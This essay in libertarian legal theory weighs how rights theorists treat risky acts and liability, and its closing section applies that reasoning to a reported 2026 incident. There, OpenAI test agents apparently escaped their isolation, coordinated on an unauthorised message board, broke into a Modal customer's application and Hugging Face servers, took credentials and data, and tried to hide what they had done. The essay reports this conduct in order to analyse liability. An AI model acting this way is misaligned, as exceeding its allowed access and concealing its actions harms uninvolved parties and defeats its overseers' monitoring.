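Someone must therefore decide what counts as a weapon. Block and Block let the artiste's neighbours overrule him, because they think the threatened victim's view should count for more than the owner's. They consider whether people on the ground could likewise declare aeroplanes to be weapons, and answer that no reasonable person would. Fegley and Dominiak reply by imagining a neighbour, Karen, who feels just as threatened by a semi-automatic rifle. They ask why, if she has to trust the rifle's owner to shoot only at aggressors, she shouldn't also trust the owner of a bomb, who needs much less skill to avoid setting it off. Block answers that people can aim rifles. That is a good reason to treat the two weapons differently, but it makes the neighbours' feelings irrelevant.

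Fegley and Dominiak also argue that possession cannot violate anyone's rights, because only acts can do so and possession is not an act. Acquiring a bomb is an act, they say, but a buyer who keeps it secret threatens nobody, just as a man alone in his house threatens nobody by vowing to beat up Block. Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control*, argues that owning a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. He compares the owner to someone who keeps stolen goods or a kidnapped person in his basement. Fegley and Dominiak (2025), in *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control*, answer that the act of kidnapping ends when the kidnapper locks the door, since otherwise he would still be committing it while asleep or even after his death.

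That answer is hard to accept. In Rothbard's example of trespass, a car left on your lawn keeps taking up your space while its owner sleeps. Block's comparison fails because the stolen goods and the kidnapped person don't belong to the man keeping them, whereas the bomb belongs to the man keeping it and is in his own basement.

Block's other arguments are about danger. In passages that Fegley and Dominiak quote, he says he has no right to swing his arms if there is "even a danger" of hitting someone's nose, and that an atom bomb in a city basement is a clear and present danger. They object that he assumes what he has to prove. He also abandons the distinction between weapons and other things, since a reactor or a virus laboratory can be a clear and present danger too.

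The original paper showed signs of this. Block and Block wondered what to do about a bomb whose trigger lies a mile from the rest of it, or 100 yards, or a millimetre. They were inclined to require a reasonable distance, because a sneeze might set off a bomb with its trigger right beside it, but they admitted there was no precise answer. Moving the trigger changes only how easily the bomb could explode, not what it is for or whether anyone can aim it.

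### "To save ourselves"

The 1982 article contains two passages that might justify force against dangerous things that are not weapons. In one, a footnote, Rothbard quotes Benjamin Tucker, who allowed force in doubtful cases when the need "to save ourselves" is urgent.

Tucker's exception, as he worded it, applies when it is unclear whether the alleged offender is an invader. Suppose a man is emptying a tanker into a town's reservoir, and nobody can tell whether the liquid is poison or an ordinary water treatment. If there is no time for a test, Tucker would let the townspeople stop him. The exception does not cover a virus in a laboratory freezer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping this year, because everyone knows what the laboratory is doing and the only doubt is about what will happen later.

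A bolder reading is possible, because Tucker requires an immediate need for a *solution* and does not mention an immediate attack. Suppose someone is about to switch on a machine that will release a plague in ten years and that nobody will be able to switch off. The attack is ten years away, but today is the last chance to prevent it. Block reasons similarly about a woman whose husband beats her. Fegley and Dominiak deny that killing him in his sleep would be self-defence, since no attack is under way or imminent. Block replies that she would be justified if she had no other way to avoid future beatings. But her husband has already beaten her, so he is undoubtedly an aggressor. Rothbard's overt-act test also depends on how far an attack has gone, and he gives no sign that a lack of alternatives could replace that test.

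Rothbard may not have wanted Tucker's exception. He quotes Tucker to support the claim that, when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, the only proper course is "to do nothing". In 1963 he had denied that saving oneself excuses violence against an innocent person. If the man at the reservoir turns out to be treating the water, the people who stopped him by force are liable to him, however frightened they were. At most, Tucker's exception lets people act on a guess, but they are liable if they are wrong.

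Block came to a similar view when he imagined all-powerful Martians who would blow up the Earth if people adopted certain libertarian policies. In the 2000 paper, he and Matthew Block had called "Justice though the heavens fall" an apt description of libertarianism. But he was unwilling to recommend the Earth's destruction, and instead recast libertarianism as the theory of punishment that he also applied to the Coke machine. On Econlib, Caplan calls this a "strange new epicycle". Rothbard had said something like Block's view in 1963, when he allowed that a court might go easy on a man who attacked an innocent person to save his family.

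### The first victim

The passage about radio waves is more useful because broadcasting is a peaceful activity. Rothbard would let a court stop a broadcaster whose waves have provably made someone ill, even if the broadcaster only wanted to play music. The court's order would also protect listeners who were not yet ill, so he did allow force against a peaceful activity to prevent future injuries.

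But somebody has to be injured first. Suppose a little of the virus escapes from the laboratory and makes a neighbour ill, and she can prove its source because the strain exists nowhere else. A court may then order the laboratory to stop releasing the virus, and perhaps to stop working with it if there is no other way to contain it. If small leaks are a hundred times as common as leaks that start a pandemic, the first leak will be small about 99 percent of the time. For dangers like this, Rothbard's rule could often let a court act in time, provided the victims of small leaks can prove their cases. The rule is useless against a danger that has no minor form, because the first proven victim would be a victim of the catastrophe.

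The order would bind only the laboratory that leaked. A second laboratory with the same virus and the same faulty freezer could keep operating as long as nothing had escaped, like the builder whose house survived the earthquake. The argument against nuclear weapons would not justify closing it either if it makes vaccines, because that is a rightful use. The only remaining reason to close it before a leak is the danger itself, which Rothbard never accepted as a reason for using force.

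## How do other rights theorists treat risky acts?

Several writers who, like Rothbard, started from people's rights over their bodies and property disagreed with him about risk. One was Robert Nozick, whose defence of a minimal state Rothbard attacked, and who accepted danger as a reason for using force. Some of these writers would let people stop a danger before it hurts anyone, while others would make it harder to collect damages even after an accident. A useful test of their views is the warehouse full of explosives, which has not yet blown up but exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year.

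### Nozick on fear

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's encounter with Rothbard led him to seek a defence of the minimal state based on rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a society without a state in which most people in an area hire the same protective agency, but a few independents punish wrongdoers themselves. An independent might punish one of the agency's clients for something the client did not do, and if the agency has to wait to find out, the client may already be dead. Nozick thinks the agency may step in beforehand if a wrongful punishment is likely enough. To defend this, he needs a general account of when people may forbid risky acts.

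He begins by asking why the law should forbid anything if wrongdoers fully compensate their victims. One reason he gives is that this would be unfair. Someone who takes your property and pays just enough to leave you no worse off keeps all the gain from the exchange, when you might have negotiated a better price. Another reason is fear. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will spend the month jumping at noises. People don't fear every loss in this way. Few would worry much if they heard that someone might take their car next month and pay them for all the inconvenience.

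An attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as for the injured arm. But if the law permits attacks as long as the attacker pays, people who are never attacked will also be afraid, and nobody will owe them compensation because no particular attacker caused their fear. Nozick concludes that the law may forbid acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. This argument covers some cases that the overt-act test misses. Alice never knew about the rifle behind Carl's curtain, but anyone living under a law that permitted hidden rifles would have reason to fear them.

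The argument from fear seems to cover the warehouse only while the neighbours are afraid of it. After thirty years without an explosion, they may have stopped thinking about it, although the explosives are no safer than before. Nozick sees this difficulty and admits that if people who grew up among random attacks learned to tolerate them, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why the law forbids such acts. In a footnote, he also asks whether someone who creates a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of paying compensation.

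His other reason, that some harms are beyond compensation, does not depend on how people feel. If the law permits an act only when the victim receives full compensation, it in effect forbids the act when full compensation is impossible, and nobody can compensate the dead. Taken strictly, this would forbid everything that might kill someone, including driving. Nozick therefore considers paying people for the risk itself. Suppose that the warehouse owner must pay $1 million to the estate of anyone the explosives kill. Each neighbour could sell the right to that payment to a company, which would give him at most its expected value for the year:

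1/1,000 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

The neighbour could then spend the money while he was alive. Nozick thinks people might find this reasonably satisfactory in advance, although it would not fully compensate anyone who died. Paying directly for every small risk people impose on one another would be fairer, but he thinks working out and collecting the payments would cost an enormous amount.

None of this tells us how likely a harm must be before the risk violates someone's rights. One could multiply the probability of the harm by its size and set a limit on the result. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so the limit could hardly be higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death already reaches it:

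1/1,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.01

Such a limit would forbid almost everything. Nozick writes that it is "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the tradition to draw the line, and Friedman found much the same difficulty in Rothbard.

### Paying the person who has to stop

Nozick thinks that people may sometimes forbid a risky act, but his main proposal, the principle of compensation, requires them to make up for the disadvantage they impose on the person they stop. For example, an epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive, they become safer, but he has to pay for taxis. Nozick first states the principle for activities that most people engage in and that play an important part in their lives, but that are especially dangerous when a particular person does them.

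The principle does not require compensation in every case. If someone tries to play Russian roulette on you, you may stop him without compensating him. Nozick also says that people who live near a factory need not compensate its owner for giving up a very risky but efficient process, even one that would be harmless if all went well. The warehouse resembles the factory, so the neighbours could presumably make the owner move his explosives without compensating him.

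This result seems right, but it depends on how common the activity is. In a mining town where every household kept dynamite in a shed, storing explosives would be an ordinary and important part of life. Neighbours who wanted to stop one unusually careless miner might then have to pay him, although his dynamite would be no less dangerous than the warehouse owner's.

Rothbard published his reply in 1977, and Mises Daily later reprinted a version of it. Besides arguing that only an overt act justifies force, he attacks the idea of compensation, saying that a man may not break into a house and smash the furniture merely because he is prepared to pay for it afterwards. He quotes Barnett's statement that "all violations of rights should be prohibited". On this view, giving the epileptic taxi money does not excuse forcing him off the road. This follows if imposing a risk wrongs nobody, but that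 is the point in dispute. If a serious risk does wrong the people exposed to it, those who stop the driver are defending themselves, and they pay him because he is not to blame for being dangerous.

Rothbard also argues that nobody can know how much compensation to pay. If someone slashes a painting that would have sold for $2,000, the owner may value it at far more because he was attached to it. Asking him won't settle the amount, because he can exaggerate. This is true, but the courts Rothbard proposes would face the same problem whenever they awarded damages. Nobody can say exactly how much money would make up for Raymond's bullet wound, and Rothbard still wanted Courvoisier to pay for it.

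He has a better objection about who decides. He asks why the agency may forbid the independents to use risky procedures if they may not forbid the agency's. Each side could honestly regard the other as the danger, and they might end up fighting. The owner of the warehouse could likewise complain that the armed guards his neighbours send to inspect it are a danger to him. A rule that people may forbid what they reasonably fear doesn't settle who should prevail when each side fears the other.

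Nozick also has to explain why the neighbours may forbid the storage when they could offer the owner money to stop. According to Rothbard's account, reprinted in Mises Daily, Nozick answers that paying someone merely not to endanger you is an "unproductive" exchange, like paying a blackmailer, because you would be just as well off if he did not exist. Rothbard calls this the "drop dead" principle. He objects that a bidder at an auction or a man courting a woman would be better off if his rival dropped dead, yet neither rival is coercing anyone. These examples miss the point, since the rivals are not selling each other anything. In Rothbard's other example, which is closer, a man tells his neighbour that he will put up a pink building, which he knows the neighbour will detest, unless the neighbour pays him not to. Nozick accepted that his test would forbid this bargain, but Rothbard thought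 that no plausible theory of property could forbid it.

One might want some such test anyway, because without it a man could bring explosives into a quiet street just to charge the residents for taking them away. Rothbard, who thought blackmail should be legal, would have to allow this as long as the man committed no overt act.

### One act at a time

Nozick's principle is easier to apply to one very dangerous person than to many slightly dangerous ones, as he recognized. Each act may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear, even though people have good reason to fear all the acts together. Forbidding them all would be stricter than necessary, because some could go ahead without trouble. A society might permit railways but forbid forced Russian roulette with a many-chambered revolver, even if both were equally dangerous to passers-by, because railways are more valuable. But Nozick says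 that in a society without a state, no central body has the ability or the right to make such decisions.

In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Joshua Rabinowitz (1978) argues that this problem undermines Nozick's whole approach. He discusses "non-aggressive risky acts", which people do for legitimate purposes but which may harm others. Driving and many kinds of pollution are examples. He objects that Nozick treats each such act in isolation, as if one person were exposing another to a single risk. In ordinary life, people bear risks from many others at once and also create risks themselves. Rabinowitz thinks Nozick overlooks the importance of this because Nozick assumes that any rule about risk must be one that a person could enforce alone, without a state. Rabinowitz finds no compelling reason for that assumption.

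Rabinowitz would instead choose a result for the whole area and judge public rules by how close they would come to achieving it if everyone complied. He calls a principle of this kind "law bound". It suits the example of the million people whose machines each have a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a plague. Suppose that the residents are willing to accept a total chance of about 1 in 1,000. They could then license about 1,000 machines:

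1 − 0.999999^1,000 ≈ 0.001

All the machines are equally dangerous, so examining one would not show whether its owner was entitled to run it. That would depend on whether he held a licence. Somebody has to issue the licences, and Rabinowitz thinks it would be strange for any individual to claim that right for himself. He would therefore add further principles, perhaps democratic ones, for choosing who makes and enforces the rules. Under such a scheme, whether the warehouse was permitted would depend partly on how much danger its neighbours already faced from everyone else.

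Of these proposals, only this one is designed for risks that add up. Its main difficulty is how to choose the result. A majority might demand very safe streets for itself and send all the explosives to a district it always outvotes. Rothbard would also object that individuals cannot give officials a right to use force that none of them has. Rabinowitz says that his argument does not refute Nozick's claim that a state should only protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. He thinks it shows that even a state this small would need democratic procedures for making rules about risk.

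### Epstein's dangerous conditions

Epstein's 1973 article on strict liability describes four ways one person can cause another's injury. A may hit B, frighten B, compel B to hit C, or create a dangerous condition that results in harm to B. The last category covers things that are dangerous before they hurt anyone, and stored explosives are a standard example.

This fourth category matters when something other than the owner sets the explosives off. Suppose a spark from a passing train ignites the warehouse and the explosion kills three neighbours. The owner caused their deaths in Epstein's sense because he put the explosives there, however carefully he stored them. This holds even though it would be odd to say that he hit the neighbours, since he may have been asleep.

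Rothbard, whose model was "A hit B", required evidence that the defendant had "initiated an overt physical act" that invaded the victim's person or property. On a strict reading, merely storing explosives is not such an act, so the neighbours would have no claim even after an explosion. Rothbard probably did not intend this, since he would make a builder pay when a house collapses on its buyer, and a badly built house is a dangerous condition rather than a blow. But it is hard to explain why the builder is liable without something like Epstein's fourth category.

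The category does not itself let anyone remove the explosives beforehand, because the condition must first result in harm. Epstein is more willing than Rothbard to use legislation for prevention. In *Property Rights, State of Nature Theory, and Environmental Protection* (2009), he argues that private property already protects the environment in many ways. For instance, a company that owns a forest has a reason not to cut the trees too early, unlike one that only has permission to log public land. But he thinks that "cautious legislative intervention" can sometimes do better, if the constitution protects owners from having their property taken without compensation. He could therefore accept a law requiring thick walls around explosives, and the dispute would be over whether the public had to help pay for them.

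Someone has to decide which conditions are dangerous. A haystack can catch fire and burn down a street, but few people would class it with a ton of explosives, because the explosives are more likely to kill people and would probably kill more of them. Strict liability is attractive partly because it spares courts this kind of estimate, but Epstein's fourth category seems to require it again.

### Accidents, fault and intention

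Other followers of Rothbard thought that he had made liability for accidents too broad. Hoppe (2004), in *Property, Causality, and Liability*, argues that a person should be liable for an injury only if he caused it and was at fault, either because he intended it or because he was negligent. Hoppe takes the fault requirement from the German philosopher Adolf Reinach, who wrote about causation in criminal law. Hoppe's own reason for it is that people are responsible only for their actions, and an action involves a purpose as well as a bodily movement. Rothbard had recognised this in the case of property, since picking some berries does not make a man the owner of the bush.

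Hoppe would not hold a driver liable for killing a man who jumps into the road from behind a tree, a landowner liable when lightning brings his tree down on a neighbour, or a hunter liable when his stray bullet wounds a companion. He thinks people should bear the risk of such accidents themselves and insure against them. He thinks Rothbard would probably have agreed, because Rothbard also held that everyone must bear a proper burden of risk. That is doubtful in the case of the bullet, because Rothbard held Smith liable for accidentally shooting the bystander Brown, even though Smith was defending himself. One could argue that the cases differ because the wounded hunter accepted the danger by joining the hunt, while Brown had not accepted any.

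Hoppe narrows liability for accidents but widens it for people who mean harm. In one of his cases, a man regularly puts what he thinks is poison in his wife's tea, but the pharmacist has sold him something harmless by mistake. The plot is discovered only after she dies in an unrelated car crash. Rothbard would have to let the husband go, because nothing invaded the wife and she never knew enough to be afraid. Hoppe would hold him liable to her heirs. He argues that a man who accidentally burns down all the trees while clearing a wood to make a park still becomes the owner of the burnt land. If failed attempts to acquire property can count, he says, so can failed attempts at aggression.

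Hoppe's verdict on the husband is more persuasive than this analogy. The man in the wood failed to make a park, but he gained his claim to the land by clearing it. A man who sets out to farm an island and never finds it owns nothing there.

Hoppe's rule does help with Carl. If Carl hoped that the machine would pick six and fire the rifle at Alice, he tried to kill her, so he would be liable even though it picked three. Dora, who neglected a worn gas valve but wanted nobody to die, would be liable only if the gas escaped and hurt someone. But Hoppe leaves it unclear how likely an attempt must be to succeed. Following Reinach, he says that an employer who sends a man into the woods merely hoping that lightning will strike him is not liable if it does, but is liable if he can calculate which tree the lightning will hit and sends the man there. Carl's one-in-six chance falls between these two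 cases, so a judge would have to decide how great a probability is enough.

Kinsella and Tinsley (2004), in *Causation and Aggression*, go further than Hoppe and make deliberate action part of the definition of aggression. They build on Mises's theory that to act is to use means to achieve an end, so they define an aggressor as someone who uses means to invade another person's body or property. Those means can include other people. If a terrorist sends a bomb through an innocent courier, the terrorist is the killer, although the courier delivered the parcel and the victim opened it. An involuntary movement, like a lightning strike, is not an action and so cannot be aggression.

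Their main reason is that someone who deliberately uses force against others cannot consistently object to proportionate force in return, while someone who never meant to use force has not given up his right to object to punishment. They still accept liability for negligence, but in a footnote they call a negligent act only "partially" intentional and conclude that the damages should be lower than for a deliberate one. The following table shows what these views imply if the warehouse explodes.

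| Cause of the explosion | Epstein's strict liability | Hoppe | Kinsella and Tinsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stray spark, despite every precaution | Owner pays | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay |
| A fault the owner carelessly ignored | Owner pays | Owner pays | Owner pays reduced damages |
| The owner lights the fuse to kill a neighbour | Owner pays | Owner pays | Owner pays in full |

Neither Hoppe nor Kinsella and Tinsley give the neighbours grounds to remove the explosives before they go off, because the owner is not trying to hurt anyone. After an explosion, their views leave more of the loss with the victims than strict liability would. Suppose a careless owner destroys a neighbour's house that costs $200,000 to rebuild, and a court halves the damages because he meant no harm. The neighbour must then pay the other $100,000. Kinsella and Tinsley treat damages as a kind of punishment,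 which may reasonably depend on intent, but damages also compensate the victim, and the cost of rebuilding is the same whatever the owner intended. Rothbard made this objection to excusing Courvoisier, and it is stronger here because the neighbour played no part in the accident.

### Dangerous people

Randy Barnett, who gave Rothbard the wording of the overt-act test, later allowed more defence against people who have already proved dangerous. In *The Structure of Liberty* (1998), he argues for what he calls extended self-defence. Someone's past crimes can communicate a threat of more, much as a drawn gun does, and others may then confine him to protect themselves, even if no new attack is under way. Rothbard's test would not permit this, because a man walking down the street after serving his sentence is not committing an overt act.

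Barnett's rule depends on what a particular person has done, so it would not permit Rothbard's example of locking up all the teenage boys in a group with a high crime rate. It still relies on prediction, and it would confine some people who would never have committed another crime. The rule also covers only dangerous people, so it does not apply to the warehouse. The owner has a clean record and wishes his neighbours well, so he has communicated no threat to anyone.

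### Weighing impositions

Lester's rule of choosing the smaller imposition can apply to the warehouse whatever its owner intends. The danger imposes on the neighbours, and making the owner build walls or move the explosives would impose on him. At one expected death a year, the danger is surely a greater imposition than the cost of some walls. If the walls made an explosion extremely unlikely, closing the warehouse might be a greater imposition than the remaining danger.

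Lester, in *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, defends this approach against Block. Block imagines that he would value punching Lester on the nose at $100, while Lester would value avoiding the punch at only $80, which would seem to justify it. Lester replies that the punch would impose on him without his agreement, and that a rise in total wealth is irrelevant. He weighs what people impose on one another, not every benefit they might enjoy. He doesn't think the weighing has to be exact, since we can tell that an elephant is heavier than an ant without weighing them. He thinks courts could settle most disputes by asking what a reasonable person would find burdensome.

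Many cases are harder. Suppose each of the 1,000 neighbours had only a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed by an explosion in a given year, but moving the explosives would ruin the owner. Each neighbour would bear a far smaller burden than the owner, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the neighbours' burdens add up to more than his.

Block thinks no weighing is necessary. He says the question is whether aeroplanes are a *threat* to the people below, not whether they are a risk, and that given their safety record they are not a threat. But he adds that if crashes per passenger mile quadrupled, and then quadrupled again, flying would be approaching the grey area where a risk becomes a threat, if not already past it. Lester asks by what theory Block decides where that area begins. Planes that crashed sixteen times as often would still carry the same passengers for the same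 purposes, and nobody on board would intend to hurt anyone on the ground. Only the probability of a crash would have changed, so Block's distinction between a threat and a risk depends, at least here, on the size of the risk.

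## Would AI developers count as aggressors?

Much of what people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) resembles the warehouse, because the harm has not happened yet. In July 2026, however, AI agents broke into the computers of a company that had no part in their task. (An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses those steps itself.) The break-in had a real victim, so it is an easier case for Rothbard's doctrine than disasters that might happen.

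### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had cut the models off from the internet and meant them to work separately, but they got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left one another messages on a shared system and began looking for answers to their test problems on other companies' machines. They took over an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal, then entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. None of this improved their test scores.

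Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the researchers found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

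The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers seems to meet Rothbard's requirement that an invasion be physical, even though nobody from OpenAI went near them and only signals arrived. An intruder's code takes up memory and processing time, much as a car parked on someone's lawn takes up space, and an intruder who controls a server can shut its owner out. By contrast, the closest case in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* is radio, which Rothbard did not count as an invasion of land because it leaves the owner's use undisturbed. He distrusted new torts unless they merely applied old principles to new technology, and counting this intrusion as an invasion seems to do only that.

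Ordinary visitors to a website also use a little of its owner's processing time, but the owner has invited them. The agents got in with passwords that users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. Finding a password doesn't give someone permission to use it, just as finding a house key in the street doesn't give someone permission to enter the house.

A milder intrusion would be harder to classify. Suppose an agent logs in to a company's computer, reads one file and leaves. Under Rothbard's rule for radio waves, the agent might not have invaded anyone's property, because the owner noticed nothing and suffered no proven harm. Yet Rothbard would surely have called a burglar a trespasser for reading a diary in an empty house. The burglar takes up space in the room even if nobody sees him, and the agent likewise takes up some of the computer's memory. The company could therefore sue over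 the use of its machine, but not merely because a stranger now knows its secrets, since Rothbard recognised no right to privacy apart from property and contract.

### A bullet, a dog or a bus driver?

Even if the agents' entry was an invasion, someone has to be liable for it. OpenAI describes the events as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Rothbard rejected vicarious liability, which makes one person pay for another's wrong. Medieval law held a master liable for the wrongs of his servants, serfs, slaves and wife. Modern law holds employers liable for the wrongs of their employees, and Rothbard thought the real reason was that employers have more money.

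One of Rothbard's examples was *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Co.* (1862). A bus company had ordered its driver not to obstruct other buses, but he obstructed one anyway, and the court held the company liable. Rothbard thought only the driver should have been liable. OpenAI had also, in effect, forbidden what its agents did, so if an agent is like a bus driver, OpenAI owes Hugging Face nothing by Rothbard's reasoning.

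But an agent may be like several other things for which Rothbard had a rule:

| If the agent is like | Rothbard's rule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A stray bullet | A person answers for an invasion he started, even by accident | Whoever set the agent running |
| A domestic animal | Owners are responsible for what their animals do | The agent's owner |
| A wild animal | Landowners do not answer for the native animals on their land | Nobody |
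| An employee | An employer pays only if he ordered the act | The agent itself |
| A car that someone has bought | The driver answers for the exhaust, not the manufacturer | The customer |

The rule about domestic animals comes from a footnote on dogs that howl under a neighbour's window and cattle that stray into his fields. Rothbard wrote that since these animals are domesticated, "their deeds are the responsibility of their owners". He did not explain why domestication matters or how the rule fits with his view that nobody is liable for another person's wrong. Presumably it fits because a dog is not a person. It can't own property or appear in court, so if its owner does not pay for the damage, the victim bears the whole loss.

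The same is true of an AI agent. Rothbard quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who objected to "making one man pay for another man's wrong". In the bus case, the victim could sue the driver rather than his employer, but at Hugging Face there was no second person to sue.

Some of the agents behaved more like employees than like dogs. OpenAI published parts of the agents' reasoning, and in some passages agents described the break-in as unethical and took no part. Rothbard might have taken this seriously, since he allowed in *The Ethics of Liberty* that Martians would presumably have rights if they were conscious, rational, and able to communicate and trade with us. But if AI agents had rights on the same grounds, OpenAI could not own them, and setting them to work without their consent would be a worse offence than the break-in at Hugging Face.

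Epstein defended vicarious liability by arguing that an employer gains from his employees' work and should therefore bear the losses too. Rothbard replied that the employee also gains, by earning a wage. OpenAI could not make this reply, because its AI agents earn nothing.

On the most natural reading of Rothbard, then, OpenAI or the people who ran its test were the aggressors. Their precautions are no defence, any more than Courvoisier's sincerity was. Under Hoppe's rule, Hugging Face would have to show that somebody was at fault, and it would have plenty of evidence. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI also has monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it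 was not running them on these tests. It believes the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Rothbard says that only individuals act, not corporations, so Hugging Face would have to sue the researchers who started the test or the managers who ordered it. The managers could say they ordered a test, not a break-in. Hugging Face could instead rely on the footnote about animals and sue the agents' owners, as it might sue the joint owners of a dog. If a corporation is nothing more than its members, those owners are presumably the shareholders.

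### Who may sue?

Proof is easier here than it was for Helen and her cancer, because OpenAI has published the dates on which its agents entered Hugging Face and a list of what they took. But Hugging Face depended on OpenAI for much of this evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The agents had also tried to hide what they had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. If a developer in this position kept quiet, its victim might never learn whom to sue. Rothbard would put the whole burden of proof on the victim, and in *For a New Liberty* he condemned the subpoena, the court order that forces people to testify, so it is hard to see how his courts could make an unwilling developer hand over its records.

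Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach in San Francisco in September 2026. Hugging Face itself has not sued. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against knowingly entering computers without permission. It also relies on a new state law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

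Rothbard would have agreed that an agent's autonomy does not excuse its developer, at least when the developer is the one running it. In one respect he was stricter than California law, since he would not have required that OpenAI entered the computers *knowingly*. But he would have dismissed the case, because nobody entered LASST's computers. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explain the incident to regulators and the public. Rothbard would not have counted that as an invasion, any more than the razor-maker's loss of customers.

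Rothbard would have let Hugging Face choose whether to sue OpenAI, forgive it or take money to drop the matter, because he thought wrongdoers should be free to buy their way out of a suit. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack, but the talks failed, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia would then control any claim against OpenAI, as OpenAI itself would have if it had bought the whole company. Nvidia may not want to sue a firm in an industry that buys its chips.

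This is reasonable if the only question is what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. But a break-in is also evidence that the same agents could get into other people's computers, and those people have no say in whether the case goes to court. The other victims could still sue. Modal's customer has as good a claim as Hugging Face, though perhaps a smaller one.

In a second lawsuit, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's agents attempted dozens of break-ins, including at an Australian government site that handled health data and at two United States agencies. Rothbard would have denied that an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. He might also have denied that the agencies were victims, since he believed that governments pay for their property by aggression. The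 only plausible victims would then be the Australians whose health records were on the site, but they did not own the computer that hosted it.

### Before the agents leave the building

A developer usually trains a model on machines that it owns or rents. If the data centre's turbines send smoke or excessive noise over a neighbour's house, that is an ordinary invasion. Training the model is not itself an invasion, however capable the model becomes, and neither is using it internally to write software or run experiments. If the developer's agents delete its files or take over its own servers, the developer has damaged only its own property.

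It is not always clear where training stops and action begins. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, so an agent in training is already acting. OpenAI traces the message board to a training run on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission, and the agents entered the Modal customer's application on or soon after 9 July. For more than six weeks, then, the agents had repeatedly escaped their limits but, as far as OpenAI's account shows, had not yet taken over anybody else's machine. Under the overt-act test, no outsider could justly have used force to stop the tests during those weeks, even if OpenAI had made them public.

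The test becomes easier to apply once agents start trying to break into a particular company's systems. That company may lock them out and delete their code. Rothbard would have let it go further, since he thought owners could use any force they liked against a thief until the crime was over, and he was willing to let them shoot looters. The company could presumably disable the computers the attack was coming from.

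This right would be dangerous to exercise. OpenAI's agents had kept a foothold in the Modal customer's application so they could launch later attacks from it. If Hugging Face had traced an attack there and wiped the machine, it would have destroyed another victim's property. Rothbard would have made Hugging Face pay for that, just as Smith must pay the bystander Brown.

### Selling the model

Rothbard's doctrine is much more lenient toward a developer once it sells a model to the public. He wanted to bring back the nineteenth-century rule of privity, under which the buyer of a faulty product may sue only the party he had a contract with. If your watch doesn't work, you sue the shop, the shop sues the wholesaler, and so on back to the factory. He extended the idea to car exhaust, arguing that the polluter is the car's owner and not its manufacturer, since for all the manufacturer knows, the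 buyer will drive the car in an empty desert or just keep it in a garage to look at.

If a criminal buys an AI agent and orders it to break into a bank's computers, he is the aggressor and the agent is his tool. The developer did not break into anything and, like Rothbard's carmaker, could say that it did not know how he would use the product. That would be true even if it had good reason to expect that one customer in a thousand would do something similar.

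Suppose an honest shopkeeper asks the agent to find cheaper suppliers, and it breaks into a competitor's computer to read the price list. The car rule makes the shopkeeper pay, and the dog rule probably does too if he owns the agent. He could sue whoever sold him the agent, claiming it was faulty. The loss might reach the developer this way, but only if the shopkeeper can pay the competitor and his contract doesn't say he uses the agent at his own risk.

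Customers' agents might also work together, as OpenAI's did. Suppose ten customers who have never met each own one agent, and the ten agents find each other and break into a bank. Because the owners did not act together, the bank would be like someone suing ten separate polluters. It would have to prove which part of the damage each agent did, even though the break-in may have required all ten.

Rothbard recognized that suing thousands of drivers over a little exhaust each is hopeless, and he suggested what he called a partial way out. In a libertarian society, roads would be private, so the exhaust would drift from the road owner's property into the lungs of people living nearby. They could sue the owner, who would then have a reason to keep dirty cars off his road.

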